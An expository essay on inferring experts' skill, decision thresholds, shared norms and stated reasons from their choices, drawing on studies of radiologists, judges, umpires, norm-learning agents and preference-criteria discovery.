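A radiologist's diagnosis depends on four things. She sees evidence, such as the X-ray and the note that came with it. Her skill determines how accurately she turns this evidence into a probability that the patient is ill. Her decision threshold is the probability above which she acts. And she may slip, deciding differently from how she usually would on the same evidence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than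 at the beginning. They know of no program for automating medical judgement that allows for this, and the training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

### Where to draw the line

Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability *p*. If the doctor treats, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false alarm. If the doctor doesn't treat, there is a *p* chance of a miss. Treating is better when (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) is less than *p* × (cost of a miss), which means

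$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a disease probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Conversely, a doctor who treats patients above 10 per cent and nobody below behaves as if a miss were nine times worse than a false alarm.

An observer can't infer the risk threshold at which a doctor treats from how often the doctor treats. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Doctor A can sort them into 100 with a risk of 80 per cent, 100 with a risk of 15 per cent and 800 with a risk of about 0.6 per cent. Doctor B reads X-rays less well and can only separate 200 patients with a risk of 30 per cent from 800 with a risk of 5 per cent. Doctor A treats anyone above 10 per cent and Doctor B treats anyone above 20 per cent, so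 each treats 200 patients.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 200 | 200 |
| Ill patients treated | 95 | 60 |
| Healthy patients treated | 105 | 140 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 40 |

Doctor A treats 200 patients out of caution, and would treat only 100 with Doctor B's threshold. Doctor B treats 200 because they all look equally suspicious to Doctor B. A hospital that compared treatment rates would think the doctors were alike. If it told both to use a threshold of 20 per cent, Doctor A would miss 20 cases instead of 5, and Doctor B would still miss 40.

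### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

In practice, doctors may also treat more patients because more of their patients are ill. Random assignment gives every doctor a similar mix of patients, which removes this explanation and provides a test for differences in skill. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and one diagnoses 20 more patients per 1,000. Between 0 and 20 of those patients really have pneumonia, so she must miss between 0 and 20 fewer cases than her colleague. If she misses more cases than her colleague, the two can't be equally skilled.

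In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) applied this reasoning to emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where X-rays usually go to whichever radiologist is on call. Their main sample has 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists. They counted a case as a miss if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within the next ten days.

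Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 per cent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, which differences in threshold alone can't explain. An analyst who assumed that all the radiologists were equally skilled would have to conclude that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it.

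Radiologists with high diagnosis rates saw slightly sicker patients, so the assignment was not perfectly random. But the pattern was stronger in 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were balanced across radiologists, and it held under all 1,024 combinations of patient characteristics that the researchers tried as controls.

Estimating the thresholds takes a further assumption, because the decisions alone give only a range. Doctor A accepts 85 false alarms to find the 15 cases in the middle group, or 5.7 for each case, but won't accept 795 to find the 5 in the lowest group, or 159 for each. So Doctor A treats a miss as between 5.7 and 159 times as bad as a false alarm. Chan and colleagues narrowed such ranges to single estimates by assuming that the severity of the illness and the radiologist's impression of it follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. Under that assumption, each level of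 skill gives a smooth curve of false alarms against cases found, and the radiologist's position on the curve shows the trade-off she accepts.

On average, radiologists' impressions correlated at 0.85 with the patient's true condition, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 13 per cent. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 5.60 and 7.91, which imply thresholds of about 15 and 11 per cent. If all radiologists were equally skilled, diagnosis rates would vary 39 per cent less and miss rates 78 per cent less. If they all gave misses the same weight relative to false alarms, diagnosis rates would vary 29 per cent less, but the variation in miss rates would not change significantly.

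When a missed diagnosis is this harmful, a less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose more patients, because she can confidently rule out fewer. Chan and colleagues calculate that forcing all radiologists to use the same cut-off for how suspicious an X-ray must look would do more harm than good. Combining the impressions of two radiologists would remove up to 35 per cent of the total harm from errors, if they erred independently.

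The estimated preferences may also reflect experts' mistaken beliefs about their own skill. A radiologist who underestimates her skill will usually diagnose more patients than she should, and the model will then overestimate her dislike of misses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such beliefs from preferences, which is the same difficulty as with the cautious tennis players.

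### When every outcome is known

*Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023) studies 36,972 consultations at 175 Danish general practice clinics. In these consultations, the doctor suspected a urinary tract infection and sent a sample to a hospital laboratory. The result takes about three days and the patient may need antibiotics at once, so the doctor may have to decide whether to prescribe before seeing it. Because the result arrives whatever the doctor decides, the study avoids much of the guesswork about outcomes.

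Before seeing the test results, the doctors prescribed antibiotics to 60 per cent of the patients who had a bacterial infection and 26 per cent of those who did not. Their overall prescribing rate was 39 per cent, close to the infection rate of 38 per cent, so comparing only these two rates would make their judgement look better than it was.

Danish patients belong to a local practice, so clinics see different kinds of patients. Ribers and Ullrich adjusted for these differences with an algorithm trained to predict each patient's risk from medical and demographic records. The predictions also let them separate two kinds of skill. A doctor who prescribes more often to patients with a higher predicted risk is using the kind of information found in the records. A doctor who prescribes more often to those who later test positive, among patients with the same predicted risk, is learning something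 from the examination.

In their model, every prescription does social harm by promoting antibiotic resistance, and the harm of leaving an infection untreated while waiting for the test result is set at 1. A doctor should prescribe when the probability of infection is higher than the weight the doctor gives to resistance. In the 2020 version of their paper, Ribers and Ullrich estimated an average weight of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across doctors, so the average doctor would prescribe when the probability of infection is above 56 per cent. This threshold is much higher than the radiologists' 13 per cent, partly because an antibiotic adds to resistance even when the patient needs it. In the same version, they estimated that over a third of doctors made no use of the kind of information in the records.

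These estimates seem sensitive to the details of the model. The 2020 version predicted that just showing doctors the algorithm's predictions would cut prescribing by 25.4 per cent, but the 2023 version concludes that doctors would also need an incentive to prescribe less. It also finds that a simple rule based on predicted risk would cut prescribing by 8.9 per cent and unnecessary prescribing by 22.7 per cent. That reduction comes partly from better information and partly from replacing the doctors' view of resistance with that of whoever wrote the rule.

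### Outcomes that nobody sees

Radiologists' diagnoses can be only partly checked, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. The same problem arises with bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

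Random assignment helps here too. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 8 of them fail to appear. Of the 20 in jail, anywhere from none to all might have failed to appear if released. A lenient judge with a similar mix of defendants releases 95 of 100, and 14 fail to appear. Between 14 and 19 of every 100 defendants would therefore fail to appear if all were released. The strict judge released only 8 such people, so the 20 detainees must include between 6 and 11, a rate of 30 to 55 per cent. By similar reasoning, Chan and colleagues showed that between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent of their patients had pneumonia, and they used the assumption about bell-shaped distributions to narrow this to 5.1 per cent.

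If all judges ranked defendants by risk equally well, lenient judges would release everyone strict judges release, plus the next-safest defendants. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Jon Kleinberg and others that crime rises with leniency about as much as it would if lenient judges picked the extra defendants at random. Assuming that leniency reflects only preference is therefore as doubtful for judges as for radiologists.

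Ashesh Rambachan devised a test for whether any threshold could explain a judge's decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of the young defendants a judge releases on a given charge fail to appear. A judge who predicts risk accurately would release them only if the threshold were at least 30 per cent. Suppose also that at most 20 per cent of the older defendants the judge detains on the same charge would have failed to appear. Detaining them makes sense only if the threshold is 20 per cent or lower. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the judge must be misjudging the risk of at least one group. This holds even if the judge noticed things in court that the records leave out, because everyone the judge releases should still be below the threshold and everyone the judge detains above it.

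The test assumes that age affects only the risk and not how bad a mistake is. A judge who thinks jail does more harm to the young could make the same decisions without mispredicting risk. Under assumptions of this kind, Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges he studied in New York City made systematic prediction mistakes. Unlike the radiologist study, this test doesn't require the distribution of risk to have a particular shape.

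### Why borderline cases reveal more

We can learn very little about an expert's threshold from decisions about obvious cases. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, however they weigh public health against personal freedom. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently.

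Suppose an emergency doctor sends home patients whose risk of a heart attack is 5 or 8 per cent and treats those at 12 or 30 per cent. The threshold must lie between 8 and 12 per cent, so the doctor considers a miss between 7.3 and 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Another thousand patients with a risk of 0 or 100 per cent would not narrow this range, but one at 10 per cent would halve the threshold's range. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to the density of cases near the threshold, so with a tenth as many borderline cases, the observer needs about ten times as many decisions.

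An observer can also recover the threshold of an expert who ignores part of the evidence. Suppose a patient's risk is 30 per cent given the symptoms and a blood test, but 5 per cent given the symptoms alone. A doctor who never looks at the blood test sends the patient home, and so seems to have a threshold above 30 per cent. When the observer recalculates every patient's risk from symptoms alone, the doctor's decisions again show a clean cut-off. An observer who doesn't know which evidence the doctor ignores can still recover the threshold if a further mathematical condition holds.

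However, the proofs assume that the observer can calculate the risk the expert faced, and that the expert applies the chosen rule without mistakes. The opposite problem to the ignored blood test occurs when the expert sees something the observer doesn't. If a patient looks pale and the records don't mention it, the doctor may estimate the risk at 20 per cent while the observer calculates 5 per cent. If the doctor then treats the patient, the observer will infer too low a threshold.

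Researchers can test whether experts use unrecorded evidence. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) describe a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that pairs patients with nearly identical records and randomly swaps the doctor's decisions within each pair. If the doctor used only the records, the swaps should not affect how well the decisions match the outcomes. If the real decisions match better than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctor probably used evidence that was not in the records.

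They applied this to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding, and found strong evidence that the doctors used such information, even though a standard risk score calculated from nine recorded facts was arguably more accurate than the doctors. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical values for all nine facts. The doctors' decisions still helped predict which patients in a group would do badly. But most groups contained only a handful of people, too few to show which kinds of patients the doctors were better at judging.

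### What a program learns by copying experts

A program trained to predict experts' decisions learns their reading of the evidence and their decision threshold together. Experts' random mistakes partly cancel out over many cases, so the program may be more consistent than the people it copies. But errors that most experts share don't cancel out, so the program will learn them along with the experts' skill.

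For example, doctors grade knee X-rays for signs of arthritis, and Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades could overlook real damage. A program trained to reproduce the grades could not help decide between these explanations.

Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) instead trained a program to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported. The doctors' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, while the program's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. Since the program used only the image, much of the gap seems to reflect something visible in the knee that the standard grades leave out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude from this study that doctors are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients,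 and that programs trained on doctors' judgements will reproduce this error.

The improvement came from changing what the program had to predict. Pain is also a mental state, but the researchers could measure it by asking patients, who can say that a knee hurts without knowing why.

### Two strike zones

In baseball, the umpire calls a pitch a strike if the batter doesn't swing and the ball passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this zone by the width of home plate and by points on the batter's body, so it is a rectangle when seen from the front. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reproduce a 2010 analysis in which the zone umpires actually called was an irregular oval, shorter and wider than the rectangle, so a robot umpire trained on past calls would learn the oval.

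The oval shape of the zone that umpires call must come from something they share, because random errors in applying the rulebook would fall on both sides of each line and leave the average zone rectangular. It could come from a common error of perception, since the corners are hard to judge, or from an unwritten rule that players know and expect. The calls fit both explanations, so someone who wants to automate the umpire's standard has to choose between them.

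In Major League Baseball, human umpires still call every pitch, but since the 2026 season players have been able to appeal a limited number of calls to a camera system. The league set the strike zone for this system as a flat rectangle above the middle of home plate, 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and its bottom at 27 per cent. For a batter six feet tall, the zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

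The automated zone differs from both the zone umpires call and the one in the rulebook. The rulebook zone has depth as well as height and width, so a ball can clip its front edge and drop below it before reaching the middle of the plate. Its top and bottom also depend on where the batter's shoulders, belt and knees are as he prepares to swing, while those of the automated zone depend only on the batter's height. To get a standard precise enough for a machine, the league had to change the written one slightly.

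### When nobody knows the right answer

The league could settle on a rectangle because it sets the rules of baseball. For many expert judgements, such as how good an essay is, no one has that authority and there is no later outcome to check against. Researchers can still learn something by having experts judge the same case more than once.

Suppose an examiner marks the same essays as pass or fail twice, a few months apart, and remembers none of them. If the examiner slips at random on 10 per cent of readings, the two verdicts will differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of the essays. An observer who sees 18 per cent disagreement can infer the 10 per cent slip rate only by assuming that the examiner is usually right by his or her own standard, because a slip rate of 90 per cent would produce the same disagreement. If the examiner always marks down untidy handwriting, both verdicts will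 contain the same bias, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Comparing experts can expose their individual habits but doesn't explain them. In *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* (2026), readers of the same foot X-rays scored only 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some readers may have been less skilled, and others may have had a lower threshold for calling a bone infected.

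A majority vote removes many independent slips. If three readers each slip on 10 per cent of cases, at least two of them slip on the same case only 2.8 per cent of the time. But voting can make a shared error worse. In an experiment that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, 20 of 24 radiologists searching medical scans for disease didn't notice a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. If each reader has a five-in-six chance of missing something, a majority of three will miss it 93 per cent of the time. The radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, but the same arithmetic applies to any sign of illness that most readers overlook.

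The rule for combining opinions also sets its own threshold. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026), three radiologists looked for tuberculosis in scans from a group that included 55 people with the disease.

| Who decided | Share of tuberculosis cases found | Share of other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 8 years' experience | 72.7% | 82.5% |
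| Radiologist with 15 years' experience | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Radiologist with 22 years' experience | 83.6% | 62.8% |
| All three combined | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Two radiologists who had to agree | 62–69% | 82–86% |

Diagnosing tuberculosis whenever any of the three readers did found the most cases, but it raised a false alarm for nearly half of the patients without the disease. Requiring two readers to agree missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms. The same opinions can therefore lead to more or less cautious diagnoses depending on the rule for combining them, and whoever chooses that rule is deciding how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm.

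The table also shows why experience is hard to judge from results like these. The radiologist with 22 years' experience found more cases than the one with 8 but cleared fewer healthy patients, which a lower threshold could explain without any difference in skill. The radiologist with 15 years' experience did worse than the one with 8 on both measures, which a difference in threshold can't explain. But the one with 15 years missed only two more cases (17 against 15), so chance may account for some of the gap.

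### When an expert's opinion changes the decision

A hospital that already has a program for reading X-rays may want to know when to also ask a radiologist. Alur and colleagues tested whether experts add information. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that information improves a decision only if it can move the probability across the threshold at which the decision changes.

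Suppose a program estimates a patient's risk at 4 per cent. A radiologist has a one in three chance of finding the X-ray suspicious, which would raise the risk to 8 per cent. Otherwise, her reading will lower it to 2 per cent. If the hospital treats only patients whose risk is above 10 per cent, it sends this patient home in either case, so her opinion has no value for the decision. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5 per cent and a suspicious reading leads to treatment. At a risk of 8 per cent, the expected harm of sending the patient home is 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 false alarms, while that of treating is 0.92. Consulting the radiologist therefore reduces expected harm by 0.6 false alarms one time in three, or an average of 0.2 per patient.

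Shah and colleagues tested this using a program for reading chest X-rays and five radiologists who had each read the same 500 images. The test covered five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. For each pair, they compared how much the radiologist's opinion improved the program's predictions with how much it improved the program's decisions.

With a threshold of one half, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.48. When misses counted five times as much as false alarms, the threshold fell to one sixth and the correlation was about zero. When false alarms counted five times as much as misses, the threshold rose to five sixths. The program's estimates rarely came near that threshold, and in 18 of the 25 combinations the radiologist's opinion had no effect on any decision. The three cases used the same readers, images and program, and differed only in how much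 each error counted.

The researchers had no independent record of who was ill, so they took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. A radiologist who correctly spotted something the others all missed would have counted as wrong. The results therefore show when one expert's opinion brings a program's decisions closer to those of a panel, and closer agreement may not always be better for patients.

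They also used their method to choose which images to send for review. With a threshold of one half and enough time to review 10 per cent of the images, it beat the simpler policy of reviewing the images closest to the threshold in 24 of the 25 combinations. With a threshold of one sixth, the two policies tied in 22. The average radiologist in Chan's study had a threshold of about 13 per cent for pneumonia, which is closer to one sixth. A hospital with similar priorities could do almost as well by reviewing the X-rays closest to its threshold, without modelling each radiologist's likely answer.

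## Inferring the norms and reasons behind choices

A shared norm can override what each person wants. Umpires who all call the same oval strike zone may be following an unwritten rule, even if none of them prefers that shape. Similarly, an observer who sees guests leave the last biscuit on the plate may wrongly conclude that they dislike biscuits, when they are following a norm against taking it.

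*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines an action as normative if people conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative. By this definition, a behaviour can be common without being a norm. If everyone in an office drinks coffee at eleven but nobody minds when a colleague has tea, drinking coffee is only a habit.

### A norm as a shared cause

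Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, treat a norm as a hidden cause that acts on everyone in a situation, alongside each person's own desires. Their model has one person who acts and one who looks on, but it extends to any number of people. The chance that person *i* takes action $a_i$ is an average over what that person might want, *d*, and the observer multiplies these chances together:

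$$P(a_i\mid N)=\sum_d P(a_i\mid d,N)\,P(d\mid N) \qquad\qquad P(N\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\;\propto\;P(N)\prod_i P(a_i\mid N)$$

Here *N* records whether the norm exists. Suppose half of all guests want the last biscuit. Without a norm, those who want it take it, so each guest leaves it with probability 0.5. With a norm, nine in ten of those who want it hold back, which raises the probability to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. An observer who gives the norm a prior probability of 0.2 sees five guests leave the biscuit. Each observation multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so the odds rise from 0.25 to about 6.2 and the probability rises to about 0.86.

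The evidence is this strong because five different people left the biscuit. If one guest had left it on five days, a personal dislike would explain all five occasions, and the probability of a norm would rise only to 0.28.

### Norm or shared taste

The calculation assumes that the guests' tastes are independent. But if the biscuits are stale, nobody wants them, and guests leave the last one even without a norm. Suppose the observer gives this explanation a prior of 0.1, and that guests leave a stale biscuit 95 per cent of the time, the same rate as under the norm. After five guests, the norm has a probability of 61 per cent and staleness 30 per cent. The norm is still twice as likely as staleness, as it was at the start, and seeing another fifty guests leave the biscuit wouldn't change that ratio.

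An observer can learn more from a guest who takes the biscuit than from one who leaves it, because the observer can see how others react. Suppose an onlooker objects 40 per cent of the time if there is a norm against taking it, and 2 per cent if there isn't.

| Explanation | Five guests leave the biscuit | A sixth takes it | An onlooker objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 61% | 34% | 91% |
| Stale biscuits | 30% | 17% | 2% |
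| Neither | 9% | 49% | 6% |

The violation is evidence against a norm, but the objection is stronger evidence for one. The objection is weaker evidence if the onlooker had wanted the biscuit. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions matter mainly because everyone who sees or hears about them learns what is normative. For example, someone who complains to a friend about the prime minister's conduct doesn't punish the prime minister, but the friend learns how people expect a prime minister to behave.

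An apology can similarly suggest that a norm is involved. A guest who takes the biscuit and says sorry seems to recognise a standard, since eating something stale gives little reason to apologise. The apology is weaker evidence if the guest apologises for everything.

Private behaviour needs more careful interpretation. If a guest eats the last biscuit once the others have left the room, it probably wasn't stale. If the guest still leaves it, it may be stale, or the guest may have come to believe in the norm and follow it even when alone. A full plate is a better test of taste because the last-biscuit norm doesn't apply. If the guests eat freely until one biscuit is left, staleness can't explain why they stop.

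### How people infer norms

Tan and Ong tested their model on 200 Americans with two stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask for it to be returned. In the other, someone drops paper in the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after the violation and more likely again after someone objected, as the model predicts. They also expected norms to influence people's actions whether or not those people wanted to comply.

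The full model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.939 with participants' judgements, but this is weaker support than it seems. In the tray story, a version that included desires but no norm did equally well, at 0.944. The full model did clearly better only in the littering story, at 0.934 compared with 0.772. Before anyone in the stories had done anything, many participants were also already sure that the norms existed, which left little to infer.

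Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, avoided this by using cartoon characters and a norm that nobody could know in advance, such as moving in straight lines. Participants started out undecided about whether there was a norm. They thought a norm unlikely when a quarter of the characters followed the pattern, were still undecided when half did, and thought it likely when three quarters did.

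People could produce these answers just by counting. Duan and colleagues' Bayesian model captured small differences between answers better than a model that only tracks frequencies. In the strictest comparison, however, the 95 per cent interval for its effect ran from −0.04 to 0.99, so the evidence that people do more than count is weak. The conclusion from a third experiment was that people can infer a norm without first working out what the group's members want. This is quick, but it could lead them to mistake a shared taste for a norm.

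### Learning norms as a newcomer

Testing whether a group follows a particular norm is easier than finding out which of many possible norms it follows. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put a simulated newcomer among three experienced agents who gathered apples, cleaned a river and followed five norms. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms and updated its belief in each by watching the other agents, without seeing any sanctions. After 300 steps it had accepted 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only about a third of the norms it accepted were real.

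Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of real ones. Others came from the environment. For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, but nobody had moved then only because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. The newcomer also tended to miss the real norm that farmers must pay their cleaner. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so they seemed to behave much like farmers with no such duty.

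A mistaken belief about a norm can also become true because people act on it. If everyone at a party guesses that nobody should take the last biscuit, there is soon a norm against taking it. Wrongly guessing that a stranger likes biscuits, by contrast, does not change the stranger's taste. When Oldenburg and Tan started with three learners and no established norms, the learners tried out rules, took each other's compliance as evidence and converged on shared norms, many of which served no purpose.

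*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models learn norms as newcomers, using 50 arbitrary norms so that the models could not rely on rules they already knew. A model spent 200 steps in a simulated setting, such as a café or shop, where a red cross appeared above anyone who broke the norm. It then had to complete new tasks there without any violations. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time. People succeeded 88 per cent of the time, but that figure counts only the best performer on each norm.

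Most of the difficulty was in finding the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 per cent of cases when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7 per cent when the researchers stated it. The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised the inference only after it was penalised itself.

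However, the models did more than copy what everyone else did. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no sanction. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100 per cent for six of the eight norms.

### Forbidden or costly

In inverse constraint learning, the analyst already knows people's goals and infers which prohibitions would explain why they passed up better ways of reaching them. Suppose that walkers want to cross a park quickly, and that a noisy-rational model predicts that 60 per cent of them will cut across the lawn. If ten walkers all go round, the model gives this a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, but adding a rule against crossing the lawn raises the probability to 1.

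In general, let $p_C$ be the share of behaviour that the model expects to fall in some set *C*. If *n* people all avoid *C*, forbidding it multiplies the likelihood of their behaviour by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_C}\right)^n$$

This number is never less than 1, so the best-fitting set of prohibitions would rule out everything that nobody happened to do. The analyst therefore has to stop adding prohibitions once a new one barely improves the fit.

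A large utility penalty can explain the same behaviour as a prohibition. Suppose crossing a lawn carries a penalty of 5 units, where one unit is the scale of the noise in walkers' choices. Only 1 per cent of walkers will cross, and there is a 90 per cent chance that all ten go round. Seeing thousands of walkers all go round would rule out a penalty of 5, but not one of 15. It is more informative to observe walkers who have a stronger reason to cross. If a walker is late for a train and crossing becomes worth 6 units more, the chance of crossing rises to 80 per cent under the penalty of 5 and stays at zero under a strict ban.

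Real norms seldom behave like strict bans, since most people would cross a forbidden lawn to help someone who had collapsed. Oldenburg and Tan accordingly treat a norm as a cost:

$$R'=R-\sum_{\nu}P(\nu)\,C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

*R* is the person's ordinary reward, *P(ν)* is how strongly the person believes in norm *ν*, *C(ν)* is the cost of breaking it, and *ν(h)* is 1 if the person's behaviour *h* breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of a norm with a cost of 10 will break it for any gain in reward above 7.

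This is more realistic, but it no longer distinguishes a norm from other reasons to avoid a lawn, such as mud. A norm would still apply in a dry summer, when the mud is gone, so observing walkers in different weather could separate the two. The distinction matters for a delivery robot, because a robot that learns only a penalty for crossing will cross whenever a parcel is urgent enough.

### Turning judgements into written principles

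So far the observer has chosen from a list of possible norms, but language models can now propose the list. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a language model judges answers by them. Inverse constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts with people's judgements and searches for principles that would reproduce them.

1. Show a language model pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked, and ask what principles could explain the choices.
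2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Have a language model judge the pairs by each principle in turn.
4. Keep the principles whose verdicts agree most often with the people's.

The result is a short text that anyone can read and dispute, unlike a reward model with millions of parameters. But the principle that matches raters' choices most often may not be the one they used. Suppose raters preferred the more thorough answer in all 100 pairs, and that answer was also the longer one in 95 of them. A language model can measure length almost perfectly but might misjudge thoroughness in 8 pairs. "Prefer the longer answer" would then match the raters' choices in 95 pairs, and "prefer the more thorough answer" in only 92.

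In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined four methods for discovering such criteria and screened the results for misleading ones. For example, they checked whether a criterion was really tracking the time of day when someone posted a text. The screening caught all the false clues they planted to test it, such as a footnote mark that appeared on 55 per cent of successful jokes and 15 per cent of unsuccessful ones.

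### How much of a standard fits into words

Spangher and colleagues wanted to know how much of people's shared judgement such criteria can capture. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on jokes, decisions to accept academic papers and prizes for stories. For each of 42 tasks, they compared a model that saw only scores on the discovered criteria with one also trained directly on the texts.

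They measured how often each model ranks a successful text above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5}=57\%$$

of what the full model could predict. The share was at least 85 per cent in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Jokes turned out to be fairly easy to explain. Criteria captured less of the judgement when more people took part in it, which is what one would expect if groups develop standards that no member has spelled out.

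The gap could also mean that the search missed some criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of the missing criteria from how quickly the search was running out of new proposals. If the last round improved accuracy by 0.01 and one in five of its proposals was new, the missing criteria together should add about 0.01 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.0025. This estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers also calculated how valuable one missing criterion would have to be to close the gap. They do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but can't put into words.

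A study of chicken sexing shows how useful one overlooked criterion can be. Hatcheries employ experts to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. These experts take years to reach their best performance, and according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they often say they have no idea how they decide. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each of 18 photographs. By comparing the circled areas, they found that a tiny bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females.

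They put this on a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. Novices who read it improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct on the photographs, while a group without instructions got slightly worse. Five professionals scored 72 per cent, but this doesn't mean the novices had become experts. Professionals are right about 99 per cent of the time at work, where they can handle the chicks, and the photographs showed mainly rare and difficult types. Still, a large part of a skill that had seemed impossible to explain could be explained on one page.

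The experts hadn't written that page themselves. Some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. Whether a standard can be stated is therefore a different question from whether the people who apply it can state it. Spangher and colleagues' figures bear only on the first question, because their criteria came largely from automated searches and language models applied those criteria.

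Even a written standard doesn't capture everything that goes into a judgment. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. They also cite a 1999 study of clinical examinations in which experienced doctors got higher overall ratings than trainees but lower checklist scores, so a program trained to satisfy the checklist would have learned to work like a trainee.

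### Plausible reasons and operative ones

A reason can be sensible and fit the choices, yet have played no part in them. The operative reason is the one that made the difference, so changing it should change the choice. The chick study contains a small test of this. In one photograph of a female, the camera angle made the bump look rounded, and all five professionals called the chick male. Their shared mistake is good evidence that they rely on the bump's shape, whatever they say about how they decide.

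People's own explanations can fail the same kind of test. In a 2013 study by Chia-Jung Tsay, which Spangher and colleagues cite, 82.3 per cent of professional musicians said that sound mattered most in judging a performance. But when they picked the winners of real competitions from three finalists, they were right 25.7 per cent of the time from sound alone and 47 per cent from silent video, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The original juries may therefore have been swayed by what they saw. The evidence is indirect, since these musicians were not the original jurors and a player's movements may also reveal skill.

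Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked why they had chosen the one now in front of them. Only 26 per cent of participants volunteered that something was wrong. Others gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and those reasons cannot have guided their actual choice.

This is a problem for systems that infer motives and then ask users whether they are right. Zhao and colleagues built a system that infers motives from computer use. A language model groups observations from one day into tentative motives, then combines these across days. One observation can support several motives, depending on which others the model groups it with. For example, juggling administrative tasks looks like overcommitment when grouped with a record of volunteering for extra work, but like procrastination when grouped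 with a list of unfinished priorities.

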